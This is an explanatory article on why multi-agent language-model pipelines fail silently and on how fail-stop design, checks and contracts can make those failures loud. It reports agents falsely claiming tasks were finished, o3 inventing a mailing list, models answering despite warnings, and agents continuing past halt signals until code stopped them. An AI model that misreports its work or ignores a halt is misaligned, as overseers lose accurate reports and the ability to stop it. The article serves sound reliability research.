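# Making multi-agent language model pipelines fail loudly instead of silently

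## What it means for a pipeline of language model agents to fail loudly

A multi-agent language model pipeline is a chain of agents in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. An agent is a program that runs a large language model with instructions for its role, some memory of earlier steps and, usually, tools such as a search engine or a database. Companies and research groups use these pipelines for work with several steps, such as reading company filings, computing ratios from them and writing a report. Agents make mistakes, and a mistake by one agent tends to affect the output of the agents after it.

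Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, trace an error through a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. The agents, a Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer, all run OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a year-on-year rise of 8.3%, which the Writer includes in a sentence about cost headwinds and supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no access to the filings and can only check whether the text is internally consistent. It is, so the Reviewer approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Singh and Pawar deliberately put errors of this kind into the pipeline, so the case doesn't show how often they occur on their own.

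These failures also occur without anyone inducing them. In the AI Village, a public project where several agents share a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people while the agents were organising a June 2025 event. It told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, and continued even after several people told them the list had never existed.

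Engineers faced the general form of this problem decades ago when they built computers from unreliable parts, and the field of fault-tolerant computing has many remedies for it. How well these remedies work for language model pipelines depends a good deal on what kind of fault a language model produces.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that most of the field uses. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the Boeing case, the wrong figure in the Researcher's working text is an error, and handing it over is the Researcher's failure. For the Analyst, that failure is an external fault, which can lead to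 a new error and a new failure.

The pipeline as a whole, though, has not failed yet. The wrong figure is an internal error until the report reaches a reader, and any attempt to contain it has to happen before then.

A stage is one step of a pipeline, whether one agent carries it out or several copies do. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-stage example. One agent finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the official hazard statements. If the first agent picks the wrong page, the third can read the images perfectly and still return the wrong hazards.

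Engineers also classify faults by how the faulty component behaves. A component with a crash fault stops and gives no further output. One with a value fault keeps answering on time and in the right form, but its answers are wrong. One with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling different peers different things, so this class includes the other two. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages, but a Byzantine fault doesn't require malice. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so an agent could easily send one figure to the agent drafting the text and another to the agent drawing the chart.

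### Why most language model mistakes are value faults

Ordinary software reports trouble through a few standard signals. A program raises an exception when it reaches an operation it cannot carry out. A timeout fires when no reply comes within a set period. A web server attaches a status code to each reply, such as 200 for success and 400 for a request it could not read. These signals depend on whether a reply came, when it came and what format it was in. The $71.2 billion figure came promptly and was a valid number, so it would not have triggered any of them.

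*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing agents by planting faults in them. Removing a bracket from an agent's tool call made the call fail at once, because the receiving program could not parse it. When a plausible false fact replaced a true one, the message stayed well formed, so no program could detect the error by parsing it. The paper also gives one reason such errors are harder to catch between agents than in older distributed systems, which exchange messages under rigid protocols. Agents mostly write to each other in ordinary prose, so there is little a parser can reject.

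Developers can require each output to follow a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it must have and the type of each, and use a validator to reject any output that doesn't. This works very well for getting the format right, but the values can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text, document scans and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, produced output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the right answer. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" in place of "American" as wrong, so a fair number of those mismatches would be harmless. Even with a generous allowance for that, wrong values far outnumber malformed outputs.

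Forcing a model's output to fit a schema can make failures silent, because a validator that checks only the format has nothing left to reject. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take orders, with and without a mode that enforces the schema. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the mode raised the share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36% of those outputs had the right meaning. It also reduced unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3% of cases. The strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B, fitted the schema every time with or without the mode and got the meaning right in 81% to 83% of cases.

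Tools can also introduce value faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests 15 public research databases with slightly wrong queries. Suppose an agent asks how many samples meet two conditions and misnames one of them. Many of the databases ignore the condition they don't recognise, count everything that meets the other, and return the total with status 200. Eleven of the 15 mishandled at least one plausible mistake in this general way, and the worst count was 691 times too large.

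A fault that is loud at first can become a value fault as it passes through the pipeline. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system, running mainly on Qwen3-235B, in which a logging mistake put the text of an HTTP 400 error where the next step expected notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

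*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, recorded about 75% of failures as silent and 25% as explicit. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks. Both figures depend on the tasks and on what the researchers counted as silent, so neither is a general rate of silent failure.

### Silent errors, loud failures and the price of an alarm

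A silent error is a wrong output that a stage passes on, or that the pipeline delivers, without any alarm. A loud failure is one that some part of the system reports early enough for a program or a person to act before anyone uses the output. The word "silent" can have a different meaning in the older literature. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean no output at all, which is close to the opposite of a fluent wrong answer. They would call a fluent wrong answer an unsignaled content failure.

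A loud failure requires more than a line in a log. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports running 12 models on 507 simulated business tasks and sorting the failed runs by cause. An average of 77.5% of failed runs fall under tool use, meaning that a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing and the agent never effectively recovered. In most of these runs, then, the record contained evidence of the failure that someone could have noticed. But if the agent tells the customer that the job is done, the error is still silent for the customer.

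Dip and colleagues measured how well a warning works when only the model receives it. They planted faults in a database and ran seven open-weight models on it, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b. Wrong answers ended 74.0% of runs with no protection and 70.1% of runs with a plain warning that the result had failed a consistency check. The rate was 1.7% when the surrounding code withheld the failed value and accepted only checked answers. The models had mostly read the warning and answered anyway, so a warning that the next agent can ignore hardly makes a failure loud.

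Every alarm comes from a check, and a check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of right outputs it stops. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b judged other agents' results after seeing the outcome of the consistency check. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a planted fault and 13.9% of the runs without one. If every faulted run counts as a wrong output, the judge had a miss rate of 17.6% and a false alarm rate of 13.9%.

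Making a check stricter usually means that it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, so a louder system stops more often, sometimes needlessly. A pipeline that halts on every document never delivers a wrong answer, but it is useless because it lacks liveness, the property that a system eventually produces an answer. Avižienis and colleagues list safety and availability (readiness to give correct service) among the goals that designers must trade against each other. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, protective code built by Dip and colleagues answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with roughly 24.6% without protection. It reduced errors by declining to answer, and seldom recovered the right number. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and who handles the unanswered tasks.

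A pipeline can also lose liveness without gaining safety. *MAESTRO* describes a system that got stuck in a review loop, repeatedly producing responses that contained the right answer but never delivering one.

Fault-tolerant computing offers four ideas for containing errors that get past the ordinary signals. Fail-stop design, first applied to processors, makes a component halt in a way that others can detect instead of giving a wrong output. Redundancy gives the same task to several replicas, compares their answers, and either halts when they disagree or passes on the majority answer. Byzantine agreement protocols let the non-faulty members of a group settle on one value even while other members send conflicting messages. An end-to-end check, named after the end-to-end argument in network design, tests the finished result against the task's goal.

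### Ten thousand documents

We can compare these ideas in numbers using a hypothetical pipeline that handles ten thousand documents in five stages. It retrieves the source material, extracts the figures, calculates with them, drafts a text and publishes it. Each stage introduces an error into 2% of the documents that reach it without one. Every such error is a value fault, and no later stage repairs it. All these rates are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

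A document comes out right only if all five stages get it right. Each stage makes an error in 2% of the documents that are still correct when they reach it, so the probability that a document comes out right is 0.98^5, or about 0.904. Of 10,000 documents, about 9,039 end up right and 961 wrong.

| Stage | Correct documents arriving | Newly wrong | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
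| Extract | 9,800 | 196 | 396 |
| Calculate | 9,604 | 192 | 588 |
| Draft | 9,412 | 188 | 776 |
| Publish | 9,224 | 184 | 961 |

(Rounding accounts for the odd unit in the last row.)

The pipeline flags none of the 961 bad documents, and they look like the good ones, so its owner would have to check all ten thousand to find them. The reason to make a pipeline fail loudly is to avoid that check. If the same faults had been crash faults, the pipeline would have failed on just as many documents, but the owner would have 9,039 good ones and a list of 961 to run again.

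The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. At 1% per stage, about 490 documents go wrong, and at 5%, about 2,262. Real rates vary at least as widely. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on the hazard statements for nine substances, running each model about ninety times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 times in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 times in 90. Assuming that nothing gets repaired is somewhat pessimistic, since a later stage sometimes overwrites a wrong value or never uses it.

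Suppose someone adds a check before publication to the pipeline in this example, with the judge's 17.6% miss rate and 13.9% false alarm rate. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it sees all ten thousand documents in their final form. It would stop 792 of the 961 wrong documents and let 169 through, but it would also stop 1,256 right ones. Even with this modest false alarm rate, about 61% of its 2,048 stops would be mistaken, because right documents outnumber wrong ones by more than nine to one.

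## How wrong outputs pass through a pipeline unnoticed

The ten-thousand-document example assumed that its 961 bad documents raised no alarm. The best-documented real cases of such silent failure come from a personal assistant system that Wu runs, in which about 40 scheduled jobs gather material, summarise it with language models and send the results to the user through chat apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the system had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Wu traced the full chain of causes for each one.

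### Fallbacks that hide an error

A fallback is a second way of doing a step, used when the first way fails. Developers reasonably add fallbacks so that one missing file doesn't stop a whole job, but the next stage usually can't detect which of the two ways produced its input.

One of Wu's components looked for a registry file in three places, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The component switched to an unfiltered mode and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log. The automated tests passed throughout because the test files were based on the same wrong assumption about file locations.

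A weekly review job failed in a similar way. When its call to a language model failed, a simple text filter took over and sent out leftover headings as the review. The job's status file recorded that a language model had written the text, because the code wrote that line on every run. For weeks the reviews looked plausible enough to pass a casual reading.

In the ten-thousand-document example, retrieval goes wrong for 200 documents, at the assumed rate of 2%. Suppose that in all 200 cases the program fails to fetch this year's filing. If it reports the error and stops, the owner has a list of 200 documents to run again. If a fallback supplies last year's filing instead, the extraction stage correctly reads the figures in all 200 filings, but they are from the wrong year.

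An error message can also lose the cause of a failure before it reaches a person. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A backup model provider's free quota had run out, and the provider's reply included this information. But three successive programs shortened the message, so the alert didn't help anyone fix the problem. Wu counts this as a silent failure, though one could reasonably disagree, since an alert did arrive.

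Even the checks can hide errors. Wu's audit program counted only the checks that returned "fail". It ignored checks that crashed and returned "error", so it reported that everything was in order. In a later case, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time.

### Error messages that become content

The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" began with one malformed character in some scraped text. The character made a program stop halfway through writing a request, and the receiving program rejected the incomplete request. Programs normally have one output channel for results and another for diagnostics, but this job's logging function wrote to the results channel, so the error text ended up among the notes. The last model in the job was instructed to find themes across those notes, and it reported the crisis as one. Wu's most important repair was a single redirection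 operator that sent the log output to the diagnostics channel.

A failure is "fail-plausible" when the output is coherent and fits the context but is false. Language models make such failures more likely because they can continue from almost any text. By contrast, a conventional program that expected a table and received an error page would probably crash, and someone might notice.

Wu describes four such incidents. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change a macOS security setting. In another, the evening digest announced a public release of the user's project that had never happened. The prompt had included a list of relevant research papers without explaining why they were there, and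 the model inferred that the project had shipped. The remaining two are the platform crisis and the weekly review, in which an ordinary text filter produced the false text.

Wu argues that in all four incidents the models behaved as trained and the system was at fault for giving them polluted context. That seems a little generous to the models, since the one that invented the platform crisis could have replied that its notes consisted of error messages. But a developer can't count on a model to report bad input, and can fix a misdirected log today.

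### Eight weeks of silent failures

A related problem in cloud systems is gray failure, a term that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. In a gray failure, a faulty component disrupts the applications that use it while the system's failure detector reports that it is healthy. This mismatch, called "differential observability", is the defining feature of gray failure. For example, a server might answer every short test message from its monitor but fail on real requests. Wu sees fail-plausible behaviour as a worse version of gray failure, in which a person receives a false signal instead of a monitor receiving none.

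The failures in Wu's study stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. Any text in that file made the model answer each message with a short acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention, and another component stripped those codes from outgoing messages. The user received no replies, although every component worked as designed.

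In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive was failing because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. Wu went through six other explanations before finding this one, partly because the same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal.

Faults went unnoticed longest where no test ran, such as in operating system settings or in differences between the list of jobs that should have run and the jobs that did. How long a fault went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the code was.

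A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked thin or hadn't come. By the end of the study the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks. Unit tests found almost none of the silent failures, largely because, as Wu acknowledges, a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu may also be an unusually attentive reader, having set aside half an hour each week to look at the output as a user would.

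Wu also audited the checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed before each incident would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the misses involved something that no check had covered. The checks that Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the problem in 13 of the 15 incidents if they recurred. Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing repeat failures but bad at predicting new ones.

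That's probably right, but the zero needs the same caution as the figure for unit tests, because a failure that a check prevented would have left no incident to audit. The 87% is somewhat better supported than a guess, because Wu routinely broke the system on purpose to confirm that each new check fired.

All of this comes from one system on one Mac. Wu and Anthropic's Claude, an AI assistant, ran the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators and wrote the paper. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the real maximum could be longer than 60 days. The mechanisms will probably turn up in other systems that run on a schedule and send text to people, but there is much less reason to expect the same percentages.

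### How often failures are silent

*MAESTRO*, from January 2026, covers more systems in less depth. It ran 12 example systems, mostly from the official tutorials of popular agent frameworks, at least 20 times each, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Flash-Lite versions of Gemini. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the answers were correct.

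The breakdown by type makes the split of about 75% silent and 25% explicit failures easier to interpret:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% |
| Empty prediction | 15.96% |
| Exception | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

The first two rows add up to almost exactly the share of silent failures, so empty answers seem to count as explicit failures. Wrong facts, like the one in the Boeing example, make up just over a quarter of failures. The largest group is answers with too little content to use. A careful reader would notice many of these, but a program might not.

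The classification also depends on the judge. One system replied that its tools could not answer the question. gpt-oss-120b classified this as an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact, which would move it from the explicit group to the silent one. The working model matters too. GPT-4o-mini tended to give wrong facts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing. So 75% is a fair description of these runs, which used small models that are now old.

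*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a run as a "false success" only if the agent says the job is done and the database shows that it isn't. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 616 false successes, about 6% of the runs. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the device or account.

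The telecom result suggests that a second party with its own access to the facts makes silent errors much rarer, but telecom is only one domain, and its tasks differ in other ways. Advani also found that coding agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failed runs. That figure excludes agents that always reported success and runs that ended without a report, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. These were all single agents, but a pipeline stage that falsely reports success likewise leaves the next stage to work from a failed result.

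*Done Is Not Correct* (November 2026), a study of computer-aided design, counted a silent failure when an agent produced a valid solid object and claimed to be finished, but the object didn't meet the specification. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.7-Max. Agents with a single attempt failed silently in 22 of 156 runs. The count fell to 5 when agents could use tools and to 4 in a multi-agent setup. The researchers credit this drop mainly to checking the object when the agent claims to be finished, rather than to repeated attempts.

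Counting wrong final answers can miss silent errors. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) tested four models as agents that search through text and images. Gemini 3.1 had the highest accuracy, at 61.3%, but this fell to 54.0% after the researchers excluded correct answers that rested on flawed steps, such as wrong evidence or an invented source. The other three models lost between 0.6 and 3.0 points. A later stage that reuses the evidence would take in the error even though the answer was right. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* covers a similar case, code that passes its tests but is insecure.

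*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures whether or not anyone would notice them. The study collected 1,642 traces, or recorded runs, from seven agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-4 and Claude models. Six experts read about 150 of these closely to develop a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories, and OpenAI's o1 labelled the full set. System design issues account for about 44% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and task verification for 23.5%. A run can have several failures, so these percentages are not shares of runs.

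The categories don't correspond directly to the silent and explicit groups in *MAESTRO*. For instance, an agent that repeats the same step forever has a design problem, but a timeout will eventually reveal it. Verification failures are the closest match to silent errors, because a check could have flagged the problem but didn't. They include stopping too early (6.2% of all failures), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%) and checking incorrectly (9.1%).

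### Agents that trust their input

Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program written by ChatDev, a team of agents that play the roles in a software company. The program passed review because its code compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Many of the verifier agents in their traces checked little more than whether the code compiled, even when instructed to be thorough. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall objective, ChatDev's success rate improved by 15.6%.

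*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that investigate technical incidents. Wrong verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with gpt-oss-120b. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs follows from the definitions, since an agent that approves a wrong answer has both failed and verified wrongly.

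A stage may also never attempt a check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event for a prediction market. The later agents gave a confident number without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found weak, invented or unsupported evidence in 567 traces. In another 300, an agent ignored a relevant result or failed to share it. Agents misread the evidence in only 14, so better reading comprehension would prevent few of these failures.

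*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) distinguishes failure modes in teams whose agents each hold private information. Among them are "unchecked corroboration", where an agent treats another's agreement as confirmation without checking it, and "detection without consequence", where an agent notices a problem but nothing changes as a result.

Recorded runs can't easily show how much any one of these weaknesses matters. For that, Jia and colleagues planted faults on purpose, in experiments they published in February 2026. They used 15 types:

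| Where the fault lies | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that cannot work; loss of critical information |
| Memory | Lost conversation history; too little usable context |
| Reasoning | A plausible false fact |
| Use of tools | Wrong tool; wrong parameter value; malformed parameter |
| Agents' roles | Confused roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| User's instructions | Contradictory demands; vague demands |
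| Messages | Messages sent in a loop; duplicated messages; messages sent to the wrong agents |

The researchers planted faults in three systems and ran each system on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, and all its agents can read a shared pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents play a user and an assistant and shop on a simulated website. The researchers measured robustness as the share of normally successful tasks that a system still completed with the fault in place.

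The faults that were easy to detect did the least damage. Agents retried after a malformed parameter, so MetaGPT and Table-Critic still completed over 90% of their tasks. MetaGPT used ordinary code to filter out duplicated and looping messages, and completed over 93% of its tasks when these occurred. But MetaGPT completed only 45% of its tasks on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3 when the pipeline contained a plausible false fact.

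Table-Critic's loop of judging and revising often stopped errors that MetaGPT's linear sequence passed on. When the plan was unworkable, Table-Critic still completed over 89% of its tasks on either model, while MetaGPT completed 44% on DeepSeek-V3 and 56% on GPT-5. When roles were confused, Table-Critic completed 79% to 91% and MetaGPT 24% to 32%. Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops neutralise more than 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to fail.

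The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to trust because the systems did different tasks. MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic read tables, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the task. The loop also helped much less when the user's instructions were contradictory or vague. In those cases, Table-Critic kept only 17% to 41% of its tasks, and MetaGPT kept 14% or less.

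Using a stronger model didn't always help. GPT-5 handled false facts better than DeepSeek-V3 in MetaGPT. But when Table-Critic's judge was told to trust the answering agent unconditionally, and errors were planted in that agent's reasoning, the system kept 70.61% of its tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and 6.32% on GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and questioned the reasoning.

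Few developers would write an instruction that blunt, but they could easily write a milder one, such as telling a writing agent to treat the analyst's figures as final. Developers should be careful about what the checking agent's instructions rule out, rather than rely on the model's disobedience as a safeguard.

### Repeated exposure to a false claim

In some pipelines an agent hears from several others, or from the same one many times. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads in such a group, much as epidemiologists model a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. Then:

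sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The product runs over all the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first part of the formula covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that newly adopt the claim because at least one agent they read passes it on.

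Xie and colleagues studied a group of five agents that all read each other's messages. They estimated β, the chance that an agent adopts a claim in the next round when one neighbour holds it, at 0.37. If all four neighbours hold the claim and each exposure is independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63^4, or about 84%. If the agents all got the claim from the same source, their agreement may well deserve less weight than independent agreement would.

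In the model, a small error starts to grow only if β · ρ(A) exceeds δ. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections between agents feed messages back. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a hub exchanging messages with four workers. It is 0 for a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent, so by this test a chain never amplifies an error.

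In a pipeline with stages in a fixed order, the chance of surviving a handover matters more than the growth condition, because an error only has to survive each handover to reach the end. The estimate of β for a chain was 0.92. If each agent had a single chance to pick up the claim from the one before, the claim would reach the fifth agent with probability 0.92^4, or about 72%.

These estimates come from a simplified experiment with 20 trials for each layout. The planted "claim" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword. This measures how readily agents copy text, which is different from accepting a false statement as true.

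A second experiment used a real claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the system instructions of one agent at the start and counted how many agents eventually relied on it:

| Framework | Layout | Agents | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star (hub and workers) | 4 | 100% |
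| CrewAI | Star (hub and workers) | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh (all read all) | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh (all read all) | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to all the workers at once after the hub adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within about three steps. Some systems had an agent that reviewed the work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

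In the star topologies, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. A false claim that started at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a pipeline where one agent collects and redistributes everyone's results, that agent's output is therefore the most useful to check.

However, agents are supposed to believe system instructions. When the researchers sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. The adoption rates near 100% are best read as applying to errors from a source the agents have no reason to doubt. A wrong figure from the retrieval stage may be adopted almost as often, because the later stages often have no other information to use.

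Xie and colleagues then tried to stop the spread with a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends the message back for correction if it finds a contradiction. In its strictest mode, the program kept the planted claim out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. They also tested a version that screened claims but didn't block them. That version kept the planted claim out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection, and used almost five times as many tokens.

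## Fail-stop design: halting instead of passing on a doubtful output

Xie and colleagues tested a screening program that was effective only in the version that could hold a message back. Fail-stop design applies the same principle to every component of a system, so that each one halts instead of passing on a doubtful output.

### Processors that halt

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside it. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), spells this out as three properties:

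- Halt on failure: the processor halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see.
- Failure status: any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Stable storage: part of its memory survives the failure, and the other processors can read it.

Halting keeps bad data from spreading, but another processor still has to finish the work. It can take over because it can detect the halt, and it can continue from the last saved point because the storage survives the halt.

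Real processors are not fail-stop. A faulty one may keep computing and write nonsense to its disk, so designers have to add detection. In Schneider's design, k + 1 processors run the same program and 2k + 1 storage processors each keep a copy of the saved data. Before storing a result, the storage processors compare the requests from all k + 1 program processors. If one differs or is missing, they order a halt and record the failure. For k = 1, this takes two processors for the program and three for storage, and the group behaves like a fail-stop processor as long as no more than one component fails.

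The design relies on separate processors failing independently. Like any finite design, it can only approximate fail-stop behavior, because enough simultaneous failures could also disable the detectors.

Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, note that no process can reliably detect a crash in an asynchronous system, where a message may take any length of time. A halted process looks the same as a slow one. A pipeline that calls a model over the internet has the same problem, so a timeout suggests that a stage has halted but doesn't prove it. An explicit failure message is much better evidence, when the stage can still send one.

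Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, applied the idea to software at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. A fail-fast module either works correctly or detects a fault, signals failure and stops. It checks all its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. It shares no memory with other modules, so a fault can spread only through its messages.

Halting makes a system less available, but Gray found that Tandem's programs could usually recover by retrying. In the logs of one program running on several dozen systems, only one of 132 software faults recurred on a second attempt. The others mostly came from rare conditions, such as a coincidence of timing, that had passed by the retry.

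### Turning an agent stage into a fail-stop stage

A fail-stop stage needs a contract, enforced by ordinary code, that lists what input it may accept and what output it must deliver. In the ten-thousand-document example, the extraction stage could require that each filing's year match the request and that each figure come with its unit, page number and source sentence. If a fallback supplied last year's filing for 200 documents, the stage would reject all 200 on arrival.

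In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined which safeguards could have applied to the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They judged that a task contract fixed at the start would have applied to the error in 67% of the runs. In ten runs, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task, so no agent was working on the real question. A ban on storing claims without a source was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, mostly runs where an agent had invented something. Anthropic's Claude made these judgements from logs without a human check, and nobody reran the systems with the safeguards in place.

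The stage also needs an explicit "cannot answer" result that includes a reason. If a schema requires a number for cost of goods sold and allows no alternative, the model will probably supply one, even if it has to invent it. The validator should therefore accept "cannot answer" as valid output.

When a stage cannot answer, later models and the surrounding code must not make up the missing answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator. In 25 of them, the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The safest rule is for the program not to call the next stage when a required field contains "cannot answer".

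Finally, the pipeline should save each stage's accepted output so that someone can fix the cause of a halt and resume from the saved work. This helps only if the saved material is sound. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

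Code should enforce the halt as well. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents on six models with a mid-task halt signal. The agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. When the surrounding program checked for the signal and ended the run, all 120 stopped. This result follows almost automatically from the design, which is a good reason to put the halt in code.

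### Checks on format, plausibility and sources

A contract needs signals that can trigger a halt. The simplest are schema and range checks, which catch a missing unit or a negative revenue. They wouldn't catch the $71.2 billion figure for Boeing, because it is only about 13% too high and any sensible range would include it.

A second model can judge whether a figure looks plausible. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output and asked several models to find them without seeing the filings. Llama-3-70B caught 51.4%, GPT-4o 72.0% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Wrong percentages were easier to catch than wrong dollar amounts, since adding several points to a percentage often makes it absurd. The best model caught 86% of the wrong dollar amounts.

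A source check compares a claim with the document it came from. Singh and Pawar put one, a simple number-matching program, at each handover of a pipeline that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With these checks, 16.2% of the planted errors reached the final report, compared with 60.7% without them. The program intervened 266 times, only once against a correct value.

The first check, right after the Researcher, caught 75.4% of the errors, while the check after the Writer caught 10.7%. Part of the drop may be due to earlier removals, since only about a quarter of the errors were still in the Writer's text. But errors also get harder to find at later stages. In a separate test with no intervention, a similar matcher recognised 91.9% of the errors in the Researcher's text and 67.1% in the final report, because later agents had turned some raw figures into growth rates and then into prose.

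These results are probably close to the best case for a source check, because the matcher had the benchmark's reference values, whereas a real pipeline would have to find the right passage in a filing. Even so, in 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't use the correct one the check had supplied.

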